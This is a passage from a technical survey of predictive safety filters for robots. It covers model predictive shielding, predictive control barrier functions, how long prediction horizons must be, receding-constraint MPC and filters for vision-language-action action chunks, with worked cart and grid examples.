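An industrial arm can cut power to its motors and let its brakes hold the joints. A robot that balances on two legs or two wheels may fall over if it loses power, so standing upright can serve as its terminal set only while its sensors, computer and motors keep working.

Bastani discusses this problem for a pole balanced on a moving cart. An exactly upright pole at rest stays upright in theory, but the slightest disturbance topples it. The terminal controller must therefore continually correct the pole's position, and the terminal set is the region around the upright position from which these corrections provably succeed. On a humanoid robot, an emergency stop that cuts the power would disable the controller that the safety proof relies on.

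In the 2025 slides *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather criticises existing robot standards for overlooking dynamic stability. The International Organization for Standardization is preparing ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under review, so its requirements could still change. The German standards institute DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

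An IEEE study group has also called for measurable stability criteria, test methods, and standards for how a balancing robot behaves when it falls, according to The Robot Report. A designer could avoid part of the problem by making every plan end with the robot sitting or kneeling, since it could then lose power without falling. Sitting or kneeling takes longer than stopping upright, so the filter would need a longer horizon.

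### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, avoids the optimisation by using a single backup policy that the designer supplies in advance. At each step, the filter predicts where the learned policy's action would take the robot, then simulates the backup policy from that state for up to N steps. If the simulated robot reaches the terminal set without breaking a limit, the filter allows the learned policy's action. Otherwise, the robot uses the backup policy's action.

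A proof by induction shows that the filter keeps the robot safe. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can safely bring the robot from there to the terminal set in time. The robot starts in a recoverable state. If the learned policy acts, the next state is recoverable because the filter has just checked it. If the backup policy acts, the next state is also recoverable because the robot has moved one step along a safe path to the terminal set. Every state the robot visits is therefore recoverable.

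The simulation takes time proportional to N, with no risk that a solver gets stuck. If the simulation takes too long, the filter can stop it and use the backup policy, which is always safe. The part of the backup policy that brings the robot to the terminal set can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody has to verify the network in advance, because the filter checks the path it produces from each new state. If the network is poor, the filter rejects more of the learned policy's actions.

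The cart example shows a disadvantage of this method. Suppose the backup policy is to brake fully and then stand still. As before, the cart coasts from 0.60 to 0.70 m, where the simulation predicts that coasting further would end in a collision. The shield cannot choose a mild deceleration, so it brakes fully. The cart's own policy proposes to accelerate at every step, but the shield rejects this until the cart has stopped at 0.95 m. The shield then twice allows one period of acceleration and brakes again, so the cart makes two short lurches before stopping for good at 0.99 m. With an optimised plan, the cart stopped only once, at the wall.

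Some filters lie between a single backup policy and a full optimisation. The sampling-based filter above tries many random plans that end in a stop. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) sets a number λ for each group of robots that are close to one another. At λ = 0 every robot takes its backup action, so at least one safe choice always exists. Like the braking rule, this filter guarantees safety only at the moments when it updates the actions.

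Bastani tested shielding in simulation on the cart with the pole. The cart had to move to the right while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The learned policy and the recovery part of the backup policy were small neural networks, and the shield simulated up to 100 steps. Bastani compared it with the learned policy alone and with a shield that lacked the recovery network, using 100 random runs for each.

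In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy alone and both shields were completely safe. The learned policy travelled the furthest, and the shield without a recovery network travelled the shortest distance because it could not leave the terminal set. In runs of 1,000 steps, both shields remained completely safe, but the safety score of the learned policy alone fell to almost zero. The paper defines this score as the share of visited states that are safe, but by that definition it should have been at least 20%, because the first 200 steps should have been as safe as before. The score may instead be the share of runs that are safe throughout.

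In both cases, the learned policy failed when it ran for longer than it had in training, and the shield prevented these failures. The simulation had no noise and the shield used the true dynamics, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with a wrong model. The terminal set came from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, and Bastani acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not strictly hold under this approximation.

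### Recovering after a violation

A strong push can move a robot to a state from which no safe plan exists. Suppose someone shoves the cart so that it is moving at 1 m/s at 0.80 m. It cannot stop before 1.05 m, so the filter can find no safe plan and returns no action. The shrinking horizon doesn't help, because the cart is no longer on the path of its last plan.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a way to recover when no plan can satisfy every state constraint. The filter first finds the set of violations with the smallest total that any plan can achieve. Among the plans that stay within those violations, it then looks for the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. Actuator limits remain strict. When a plan without violations exists, the total is zero and the filter works much as before.

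This alone does not guarantee that the robot returns to safety. Suppose the best plan exceeds a limit by 2 cm three steps from now. One period later, the same plan exceeds it by 2 cm two steps from now, so the total violation has not fallen. Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by making the limits slightly stricter for each further step of the plan. If each step adds 1 mm, the limit three steps ahead is 3 mm stricter than the real one, and the plan exceeds it by 2.3 cm. One period later, the same planned state is only two steps ahead, where the limit is 2 mm stricter, so the violation falls to 2.2 cm.

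The plan may also end outside the terminal set. To measure how far outside, the designer gives the set its own control barrier function and adds its value to the total with a large weight. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, if the weight is large enough, the minimum total is itself a control barrier function, which they call a predictive control barrier function. It is zero in the safe set and positive outside, the reverse of the sign convention for the braking rule's h. If the robot starts in a wide region around the safe set, the function falls at every step, so the robot approaches the safe set as long as nothing disturbs it again.

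The simulations covered two systems. One was an unstable linear system with two state variables, each limited to between −1 and 1, and a horizon of 20 steps. The other was a car driving at about 5 m/s that had to stay within 2 m of the centre of its lane and within 45 degrees of the lane's direction. Its horizon was 50 steps of 0.05 s, or 2.5 s. All runs started at the edge of the region from which the theorem guarantees recovery and returned to the safe set. The simulations used exact models, so they mainly confirm the theorem.

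Recovery is useful only if the robot survives the violation. If the cart's limit is a line on the floor, the cart can brake, cross the line by 5 cm and back up. If the limit is a wall, braking only reduces the impact speed from 1 m/s to about 0.45 m/s.

The method solves two optimisation problems in each period, although the first can run while the policy is still computing its proposal. For robots that are too fast or too complicated for this, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest training a neural network to approximate the predictive control barrier function. The filter would then predict only one step ahead during operation, but its safety would depend on how accurate the network is.

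## How long the prediction horizon must be

A predictive safety filter with a terminal set is safe at any horizon, because each plan ends in a set of states where the robot can stay. Many planners have no terminal set, or only a learned approximation of one. Their plans show only that the robot can satisfy its constraints for the next N steps, so the horizon must be long enough to include a coming violation.

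### The minimum horizon for the cart

Suppose a filter on the cart predicts N steps and requires only that p ≤ 1 at each of them. It lets the cart coast for one period if some sequence of N − 1 further actions keeps every predicted position short of the wall or exactly at it. The best such sequence is full braking. With a deceleration b and a control period T, full braking takes b(N − 1)T off the cart's speed by the end of the plan. If this brings the cart to rest, the plan contains the whole stop, and an action that passes the check is safe. The horizon is therefore long enough if v ≤ b(N − 1)T, or

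N ≥ 1 + v/(bT).

At 1 m/s the cart needs N = 1 + 1/(2 × 0.1) = 6. One step covers the action under test, and the other five cover the stop.

With a shorter horizon, an acceptable plan can end with the cart at the wall and still moving. The remaining speed is v − b(N − 1)T, and the cart overshoots by the stopping distance for that speed:

worst overshoot = (v − b(N − 1)T)² / (2b).

The table gives the worst case for a cart that coasts at 1 m/s until the check first fails and then brakes fully.

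| Horizon N | Last position where coasting passes (m) | Speed at the wall (m/s) | Worst overshoot (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0 |

The overshoot with a horizon of N steps is (6 − N)² cm, so going from one step to two removes 9 cm, while going from five to six removes only 1 cm. A designer who has to drop the last step or two can add a small margin instead. For example, a four-step horizon with a 4 cm margin also keeps the cart from hitting the wall.

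Doubling the speed to 2 m/s raises the required horizon to eleven steps, and the worst overshoot becomes (11 − N)² cm. The six-step horizon that was just long enough at 1 m/s now allows an overshoot of 25 cm, as much as the one-step check allowed at 1 m/s. The v in the rule is the highest speed the cart can have after the action under test. No fixed horizon is long enough for every speed, so the designer needs a speed limit before choosing N.

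A shorter control period also requires more steps, although the total time they cover hardly changes. The cart takes 0.5 s to stop from 1 m/s, and the horizon has to cover that time plus one period. With a period of 0.01 s, the horizon needs 51 steps. Weaker brakes lengthen the stop, so if the cart brakes at 1.5 m/s², the horizon needs eight steps of 0.1 s instead of six.

With a terminal set, a five-step horizon only slowed the cart to 0.8 m/s. Without one, it lets the cart cross the limit.

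### Barrier conditions along the plan

A planner can use a shorter horizon if it also limits how quickly the robot approaches the wall. MPC with discrete-time barrier constraints does this by requiring each predicted state to satisfy h(next state) ≥ α·h(current state), rather than only h ≥ 0. With h = 1 − p and α = 0.5, the cart may cover at most half of its remaining distance in each period.

A one-step filter with this h can still fail because h ignores speed. Planning more steps ahead reduces the overshoot. Under the same worst-case assumptions as before, the overshoot is 15 cm for N = 1, 7 cm for N = 2, 2 cm for N = 3 and zero for N = 4, so four steps are enough instead of six.

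The four-step case shows why. If the cart coasts for one period and then brakes fully, it travels 10, 9, 7 and 5 cm in the four periods. The barrier condition lets it cover at most half of the remaining distance in the fourth period, so it must begin that period at least 10 cm from the wall. It may therefore coast only if it is at least 10 + 9 + 7 + 10 = 36 cm away. After coasting from 36 cm, it has 26 cm left and needs 25 cm to stop. Without the barrier condition, a four-step plan would have let it coast from 31 cm.

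With α = 0.8, a single step is enough at 1 m/s, but the cart has to start slowing down at 0.50 m instead of 0.65 m. The condition can also rule out every action while the cart is still safe. At 1 m/s and 40 cm from the wall, it allows the cart to travel only 8 cm in the next period, but the cart travels 9 cm even under full braking. Full braking would still stop the cart 15 cm from the wall, so the controller needs a fallback rule, such as full braking, for when the optimisation has no solution.

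The horizon still has to grow with speed. At 2 m/s, the four-step plan with α = 0.5 allows a 34 cm overshoot, compared with 49 cm without the barrier condition. Only a better h, such as the one from the braking rule, removes this dependence.

### When MPC stays feasible without a terminal set

For other robots, the general question is when a planner without a terminal set is recursively feasible. Control theorists start from the feasible set for a horizon N, which contains every state from which some sequence of N actions satisfies the constraints. A longer horizon can shrink this set but not enlarge it, and the set always contains the viability kernel.

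*Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann) cites an earlier result that if the feasible sets stop shrinking at some horizon N₀, any horizon of at least N₀ + 1 keeps the planner feasible. The planner chooses the first action freely, which leaves at least N₀ steps to confirm that the next state is in the viability kernel. For the cart at speeds up to 1 m/s, the earlier calculation of the kernel settled after five passes, so N₀ is 5 and the horizon is six steps, which agrees with the minimum-horizon rule. At 2 m/s the calculation took ten passes, and the rule requires eleven steps.

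Shortening the horizon by one step, to N = 5, can make the planning problem infeasible. A cart at 0.66 m and 1 m/s has an acceptable plan that begins with coasting. Once it has coasted to 0.76 m, even full braking takes it to 1.01 m, so the planner has no solution at the second step. The cart could have stopped safely by braking from 0.66 m.

*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) gives a similar example with a simulated double integrator. The position and speed must both stay below 10, the acceleration is at most 20 in either direction, and the control period is 0.05. The system starts at position 7.3 with speed 10, and the planner looks five steps ahead. The first five optimisations have a solution and the sixth has none. By the tutorial's own equations, though, full braking from the start takes the position to 10.05, so no controller could have kept the system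 within its limits. The example shows that a five-step planner can keep finding solutions for five periods after a violation has become unavoidable. The cart's case is worse, because there the planner itself leaves a safe position.

### Guarantees that depend on the cost

In a second paper, *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014) derive recursive feasibility for nonlinear systems from the planner's objective. They assume that MPC steers the system to a goal state and that the cost per step is zero at the goal and grows with distance from it. Close to the goal, the total cost of reaching it must be at most a fixed multiple of the current step's cost.

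Suppose the best plan costs at most C in total, and every step outside some neighbourhood of the goal costs at least M. The best plan then can't stay outside the neighbourhood for long. If the horizon is long enough, the predicted state just before the end must lie inside the neighbourhood, and from there the system can reach the goal. The neighbourhood then serves as a terminal set, although the designer doesn't have to compute it or add it to the optimisation.

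The horizons that this argument guarantees can be very long. One of the paper's conditions is

β²·((β − 1)/β)ᴺ < 1,

where β is at least C/M. For β = 10 this requires 44 steps, and for β = 100 it requires 917. A refinement in the paper roughly halves the requirement. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so a much shorter horizon may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't show which one. For linear systems with convex constraints, some finite horizon works for any closed region strictly inside the viability kernel. The horizon may have to grow rapidly as the region approaches the kernel's edge, which is where a robot moving fast towards a limit tends to be.

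*Recursive feasibility of continuous-time model predictive control without stabilising constraints* (Esterhuizen, Worthmann and Streif, 2020) gives formulas for estimating the horizon when the robot moves in continuous time and the controller acts at intervals. These formulas also rely on a bound on the cost of reaching the goal.

Staying feasible is also not the same as reaching the goal. Boccia and colleagues' paper on linear systems has a one-line example,

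next x = 2x + u,

where x and u must both stay between −1 and 1. The action u = −x holds any state where it is, so every permitted state is safe and a short horizon is enough for feasibility. But at x = 1 the only permitted action is −1, which leaves x at 1 for ever. A controller that starts there never breaks a limit and never gets any closer to zero.

Guarantees of this kind depend on the cost, which seriously restricts their use in safety filters. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* that they don't apply to arbitrary costs. A safety filter's cost measures only the change to the policy's action, so a low cost is no evidence that the plan ends somewhere safe.

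### Weighting the end of the plan

For ordinary MPC with a goal, a designer can keep the horizon short by increasing the terminal cost, which is the penalty on the plan's final state. *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint* (Limon, Alamo and colleagues, 2006) identifies a region of starting states in which the planner doesn't need a terminal constraint. It still needs a terminal cost designed in advance.

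Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, replace that cost with a second stretch of plan. The planner predicts N + M steps and multiplies the cost of the last M by a weight λ. Let d be the lowest cost of a step outside a small neighbourhood of the goal, and let β now stand for the cost of the M-step tail at the neighbourhood's edge. If the best plan is still outside the neighbourhood after N steps, it never entered it, and so it costs more than

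Nd + λβ.

If the best plan from a starting state has a cost no higher than this value, the plan must therefore lead into the neighbourhood. Perez and colleagues prove that the planner stays feasible from all such states. Increasing λ enlarges the region these states form, until it covers every state from which the system can get inside the neighbourhood in N steps.

The paper's example is a linear system with two state variables, one of which doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. With N = 10 and M = 6, the computed regions grow as λ rises from about 1.3 to 10,000. A larger λ also weakens the performance bound, because the theorem guarantees only that the total cost is at most λ times the best possible, though the actual cost may be much closer to the optimum. The proof assumes an exact model, and the paper demonstrates the method only on this system.

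### One step or several with a learned model

A robot that is still learning its own dynamics has a less reliable model for predicting its next state. In *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) start with a one-step filter for a linear system with unknown matrices and random noise. The filter fits a model to the measurements as they arrive and tightens the constraints by a margin that depends on the model's uncertainty. This margin is large at first and shrinks as data accumulate. If the filter finds an acceptable action, the next state is safe with at least a chosen probability.

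The theorem assumes that such an action exists. Farokhi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and propose an MPC version that plans several steps with the learned model and tightens the constraints only for the first step. They expect it to stay feasible more often than the one-step filter because it can steer away from states that would later leave it without a solution. However, it has to solve a larger optimisation problem.

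The cart example supports this expectation, since each added step brings the check closer to the viability kernel. But the paper argues the point without making a comparison, and it leaves a proof of recursive feasibility for future research. That proof would need a safe set that stays invariant despite the noise. New data would also have to narrow the range of possible models without widening it in any direction, and the planner would have to choose feedback rules instead of a fixed list of actions. Farokhi and colleagues warn that these additions could remove much of the method's computational simplicity.

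### Moving an approximate safe set along the horizon

The safe sets available for robot arms are often large and useful but slightly wrong. VBOC, for example, trains a neural network to estimate the highest joint speed from which an arm can still stop within its limits. If a planner uses such a set as its terminal set, the proof of recursive feasibility fails, because from some states in the set no action keeps the arm in it.

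Lunardi and colleagues' receding-constraint MPC handles this by changing which predicted state must be in the set. Suppose the last plan had a state in the set r steps ahead. One period later, that state is r − 1 steps ahead, and the arm can still reach it if the model is exact. The planner therefore requires the state r − 1 steps ahead to be in the set, and this requirement moves one step closer every period. A soft constraint also penalises plans whose final state is outside the set. As soon as the planner finds a plan that ends inside the set, it moves the strict requirement back to the end of the horizon.

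The method works indefinitely if the set is N-step control-invariant and the penalty is large enough. A set has this property if the robot can start anywhere in it and either stay or return within N steps without breaking a limit. For the cart, an example is the set of all states at rest with p ≤ 1, together with all states at exactly 1 m/s with p ≤ 0.75. A cart at 0.75 m and 1 m/s has to brake, so it leaves the set when its speed drops to 0.8 m/s. After five steps of braking, it is at rest at the wall and back in the set. An ordinary terminal constraint could leave the planner without a solution during those five steps, whereas the receding constraint allows for them.

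This property is also hard to verify for a learned set, so Lunardi and colleagues add a safe way to abandon the task. When the strict requirement is about to run out, a second processor computes a path from the safe state to a standstill. The arm follows its last good plan to that state and then takes the path. This method requires only that the arm can stop from every state in the approximate set and that the second processor finishes in time.

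The test used a simulated arm with three joints, which had to reach a position 0.05 radians short of a joint limit. The control period was 5 ms. The horizon was 35 steps, or 0.175 s, chosen so that each optimisation took less than 4 ms. Every controller started from the same 100 random positions. The safety margin lowered the network's estimate of the highest safe speed by 2% or 10%.

| Controller | Completed, either margin | Aborted safely, 2% | Broke a limit, 2% | Aborted safely, 10% | Broke a limit, 10% |
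|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 69 | – | 31 | – | 31 |
| Soft terminal set | 69 | – | 31 | – | 31 |
| Soft terminal set with abort | 70 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 8 |
| Strict terminal set with abort | 70 | 8 | 22 | 21 | 9 |
| Receding constraint with abort | 77 | 18 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

The plain planner broke a limit in almost a third of the runs, so 35 steps were too few for this arm without a reliable terminal set. The soft terminal set made no difference by itself. Aborting accounted for most of the improvement in the two controllers with a fixed terminal set, and a larger margin made more aborts succeed. The controller with the receding constraint also completed seven more tasks than either of those two controllers.

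The result for the receding constraint depends on an abort path that the computer could not have produced in time. With this method, the second processor has one control period (5 ms) to find the path, but the slowest calculation took 80 ms, or 16 periods. Lunardi and colleagues suggest preparing the path in advance but did not implement this. They also had to estimate the controller's normal computing time, at 3.95 ms per step, because their software could not run the method efficiently.

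### The parallel variant

Each time it plans, the receding-constraint method requires the state to be in the safe set at one particular step of the horizon, although a plan is safe if it reaches the set at any step. Optimisation software handles such either-or conditions badly. *Receding-Constraint and Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, by Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, compares this method with parallel-constraint MPC, which solves N separate problems at once, one for each step of the horizon. A horizon of 20 steps therefore takes 20 processors. The first problem requires the state to be in the set one step ahead, the second requires it two steps ahead, and so on. Of the plans it finds, the controller uses the one that reaches the set latest, because this leaves the most time before it needs another.

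Fontanari and colleagues simulated a Z1 arm with four moving joints, which had to reach a point among fixed obstacles. They ran each controller 300 times at each of several horizons, with the same 5 ms period and a 10% margin. At horizons above 25 steps, the receding and parallel versions performed about equally well, and both broke limits less often than the planners with no terminal set, a soft terminal set or a strict learned one. At shorter horizons the parallel version was the best of these, and at 20 steps, or 0.1 s, it failed in 7% of runs. The researchers again assumed that the computer could find an abort path within one control period.

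One controller in the comparison never broke a limit at any horizon. It used no learned set and required every plan to end with the arm at rest, like the cart's predictive safety filter. It was also the slowest to reach the target and had the highest average cost.

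## Planning a route around a limit instead of stopping at it

A planner can use its prediction horizon both to certify that the robot has a safe way to continue and to choose a better course. A predictive safety filter uses it only to certify safety. Its objective measures only the change to the present action, so it may leave the policy's action unchanged even when a small change now would avoid a large one later.

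One result is late braking, as when the cart with the six-step filter went from coasting to full braking within 0.2 s. Another is chattering, in which the policy repeatedly drives the robot towards a limit and the filter pushes it back. A robot can also stall if it heads straight for a flat obstacle, because the smallest change that prevents a collision may be to stop, and the policy then proposes the same motion again. The filter's objective has no term for reaching the goal, so it doesn't favour going round the obstacle.

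### Counting later corrections

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduce chattering by adding later corrections to the objective. With π(x) for the action that the policy proposes in state x, the two objectives are:

One-step filter: minimise ‖π(x(0)) − u(0)‖²

Multi-step filter: minimise w(0)‖π(x(0)) − u(0)‖² + … + w(M−1)‖π(x(M−1)) − u(M−1)‖²

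Here M is the filtering horizon, the number of steps whose corrections count. The weights w can shrink for later steps. Setting M = 1 gives the usual filter. The constraints and the terminal set stay the same, so the proof of recursive feasibility still holds.

The filter also needs a prediction of the actions the policy will propose later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues get this by simulating the policy on the robot's model for M steps. This works for a neural network, which software can query at any state, but not for a human operator. A simple approximation of the operator's behaviour could replace the operator in the simulation.

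Suppose that N = 10, M = 5 and all weights are equal in the cart example. Far from the wall, the multi-step filter changes nothing, because the cart can coast for the five counted steps and brake during the other five. The one-step filter allows coasting up to 0.65 m, but the multi-step filter begins to intervene at 0.25 m, because beyond that point the cart could not coast for all five counted steps and still stop in time. At 0.30 m, the multi-step filter applies a deceleration of only about 0.2 m/s², so the cart slows earlier and more gently than with the one-step filter.

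The filtering horizon must leave enough steps for the cart to stop. With M = 6, only four uncounted steps would remain, and they can reduce its speed by only 0.8 m/s, so the filter would slow the cart even in open space.

### The Crazyflie experiment

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the filter on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The drone had to follow a path that swung 1.5 m to either side of a centre point, while the constraints kept it within 0.75 m of that point and below 0.5 m/s. The prediction horizon was 10 steps at 25 steps per second, or 0.4 s. With M = 10, the average peak-to-peak size of the chattering fell from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. The table gives averages over five flights with each filter. A step counts as corrected if the filter changed the action by at least 10%.

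| Filter | Rate of change of the input (m/s) | Overall size of corrections (m) | Largest correction (m) | Corrected steps, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 30.3 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |
| M = 1, with a penalty on input changes | 15.9 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |

The ten-step filter intervened on more than twice as many steps as the one-step filter, but its corrections were about a third smaller overall. Whether it interferes less with the policy therefore depends on whether one counts the interventions or measures the size of the corrections.

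The last row shows a common alternative, which penalises any rapid change of the input and so changes even commands that are already safe. In simulation, this penalty distorted a fast but harmless oscillation that the one-step and multi-step filters did not change.

Chattering can be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. The filter's guarantee depends on the robot's model, which engineers often fit to smoother motion, so it may be wrong about rapid changes of input. The one-step filter chattered even in a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, where the model was very accurate. The multi-step filter cut the rate of change of the input by up to 73% in that simulation.

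The policy on the real drone was an ordinary linear controller. The simulations included two learned policies but started only from states where the one-step filter could already satisfy the constraints. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the longer objective makes motion smoother, but they do not show that it makes more states safe. It cannot do that, because the constraints are the same.

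### Training with the filter active

A policy can also learn to work with its filter. In *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig report three changes to training. The filter corrects the policy's actions during training, the reward penalizes each correction, and every episode starts from a state where the filter can find a safe plan.

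Policies were trained to fly a simulated Crazyflie along a figure of eight that reached slightly beyond the permitted region. With all three changes, the rate of constraint violations during training fell from 82.8% to 0.22%. With filtering alone, it was 8.3%, probably because some episodes began in states with no safe plan.

The average return rose from 200.2 to 214.1, but this gain is less certain because the standard deviations were 17.1 and 14.0. Safe starting states alone raised the return to 213.3, so the filter's corrections may have contributed little to the gain. Training also took about five times as long per step.

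### When a longer plan goes round

Full MPC can keep the same constraints as a safety filter, but it puts the task itself into the objective:

minimise ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N)).

The stage cost ℓ measures how badly each step serves the task, for example by the distance to a goal. The terminal cost V estimates the cost of the steps after the horizon.

The cart cannot leave its line, so a robot on a grid makes a better example. At each step, the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays still. It starts at the left edge of the map, and its goal is three cells to the right. A wall three cells high stands in the next column, with its middle cell directly in front of the robot. The shortest route around the wall is two cells up, three to the right and two down.

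Let each step cost the robot's new distance from the goal, counted in cells as if there were no wall. Staying costs 3 per step. The detour first takes the robot further from the goal, so its steps cost 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. With no terminal cost, the totals are:

| Horizon N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Detour | 4 | 9 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19 |

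With a horizon of six steps or fewer, the planner keeps the robot where it is. At the next step it solves the same problem and gets the same result, so the robot never leaves. With a horizon of seven steps, the detour scores better than staying, and the robot sets off. A one-step horizon is enough for safety here because the robot has no inertia.

### The cost beyond the horizon

A plan of N steps doesn't count anything that happens after step N. If the robot received a single reward on reaching the goal, every plan shorter than seven steps would have the same total, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between actions. A terminal cost accounts for what happens after step N. It ranks the endings that a terminal set permits.

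In the example, the cheapest route costs 19 from the starting cell and 15 from the cell above it. With these numbers as the terminal cost, staying for one step costs 3 + 19 = 22 and moving up costs 4 + 15 = 19, so a robot with a one-step horizon takes the detour.

A wrong terminal cost can keep the robot in place. Suppose the terminal cost was calculated before the wall was built. The estimated remaining cost would be 3 from the starting cell and 6 from the cell above, so staying would cost 6 and moving up would cost 10. The planner would have to look six steps ahead to find the detour, only one fewer than with no terminal cost.

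In reinforcement learning, the terminal cost can come from a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. This helps when nobody can write down the remaining cost. However, if the policy was trained without a safety filter, its value estimates do not account for the filter's later interventions.

### A shield that updates the value estimates

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) correct the value estimates while the robot is operating. Their agent learns a table Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Dyna-Q trains such a table on both real experience and experience simulated with a model.

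At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's preferred actions are safe for the next N steps. If they are not, it proceeds as follows:

1. It copies the Q-values for all states that the agent can reach within N + 1 steps.
2. It simulates many single moves from states within N steps. Whenever a simulated action is unsafe, it substitutes the fallback action, such as stopping, and updates the copied value with the resulting reward.
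3. It chooses the next action from the updated copy. A final check replaces this action if it is unsafe.

An action that leads into a wall now has the value of standing still and losing time, so a route around the wall can become the better choice. The original table stays unchanged, and the shield makes a new copy when it next needs one.

Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then placed four obstacle cells across its best path. Without a shield, the agent collided with the obstacle. A shield that replaced unsafe actions with stopping kept it safe but left it stuck. With the predictive shield, the agent looped when N = 0 and went round the obstacle to the goal when N = 1. Its paths with N = 1 averaged about 6% longer than the shortest possible over six starting cells, partly because it sometimes took a random safe action to escape loops.

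Such a loop can arise in the grid example. At the wall, the shield lowers the value of moving ahead, and the robot steps up. The cell it just left still has its old, high value, so the robot steps back down. A longer horizon also corrects the values of neighbouring cells.

Waiting is sometimes better than a detour. In a second test, a gate on the shortest path stayed closed until the third time step. The stopping shield waited and took the optimal path, while the predictive shield turned away and then came back. Jin and colleagues note that the detour would have been better if the gate had opened at the seventh step or later.

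The shield provably never allows a violation if the agent starts in a safe state and the safety model is correct. It finds the best safe route only if the model is complete, the obstacles stay still and the horizon covers every state the agent can reach. Moving obstacles are much harder to plan around, because one that can move a single cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, more than half of either test grid.

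### Filters for policies that output several actions

Many robot policies, including most vision-language-action models, output an action chunk, which is a sequence of actions to carry out before the policy receives a new observation. A safety filter can correct the actions one at a time or treat the chunk as a whole.

*VLSA* (2025) adds a barrier-function filter called AEGIS and tests it in 32 simulated scenarios and on a real robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes AEGIS as making the smallest safe correction to the model's raw action. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, also correct each action separately, although their policy outputs eight at a time. Their filter tracks the objects in the scene at every step and treats every object except the policy's current target as an obstacle.

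In simulations with moving obstacles, collisions occurred in 14 to 34% of episodes with this filter, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 50 to 90.5% with a filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start. Updating the obstacle's position clearly helped, but the filter protects only the end of the arm, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

*Intervention-Robust VLA*, which also filters each action, shows how much the route depends on the policy. A real arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. No run with the filter ended in a collision, but when the policies were trained on direct motions, the arm completed only 5% of runs with one model and 40% with another. Training on demonstrations that passed above, left and right of an obstacle raised the completion rate to between 75% and 90%. These demonstrations could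 not replace the filter, because without it one of the policies trained on them still collided in 35% of runs on the sponge task.

A check on a whole action chunk may test for task success rather than safety. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) predicts what the first part of a chunk will do and judges from that whether the task can still succeed afterwards.

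Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, do correct the whole chunk for safety. Their objective resembles the multi-step filter's, but the chunk already contains the policy's later actions, so the filter doesn't have to simulate the policy. The objective also penalises abrupt changes between actions. In a real-world trial, an arm carrying a bowl knocked over a bottle without the filter and went round it with the filter. This is a single demonstration, and the method gives no strict guarantee because its constraints are soft and no terminal set ensures that the robot is still safe when the chunk ends.

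Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keep the robot on its intended path and change only its speed. They turn the chunk into one continuous trajectory and repeatedly check that the robot could still stop safely along it. If the check fails, the robot follows the last stopping motion that passed.

In three simulated tasks with a moving object, this method completed 69 or 72% of runs on average, depending on whether gentle contact was allowed. Applied to one action at a time, it completed 41 or 44%, and a barrier-function filter completed 4%. A real arm sorting blocks beside a person succeeded 80% of the time with the method and 43% with the barrier-function filter. Römer and colleagues attribute the difference to the barrier function pushing the arm into positions missing from the policy's training data.

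Braking on the path works well when the obstacle is a hand that soon moves away, but if a box blocks the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues suggest future work on replanning around such obstacles.

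## Prediction error and computing time over a longer horizon

Predictions further ahead are less accurate, so a robot planning over a longer horizon may break a limit even when its plan stays within it. A longer plan also takes more time to compute. Either problem can be large enough to make a shorter horizon safer.

### How errors grow

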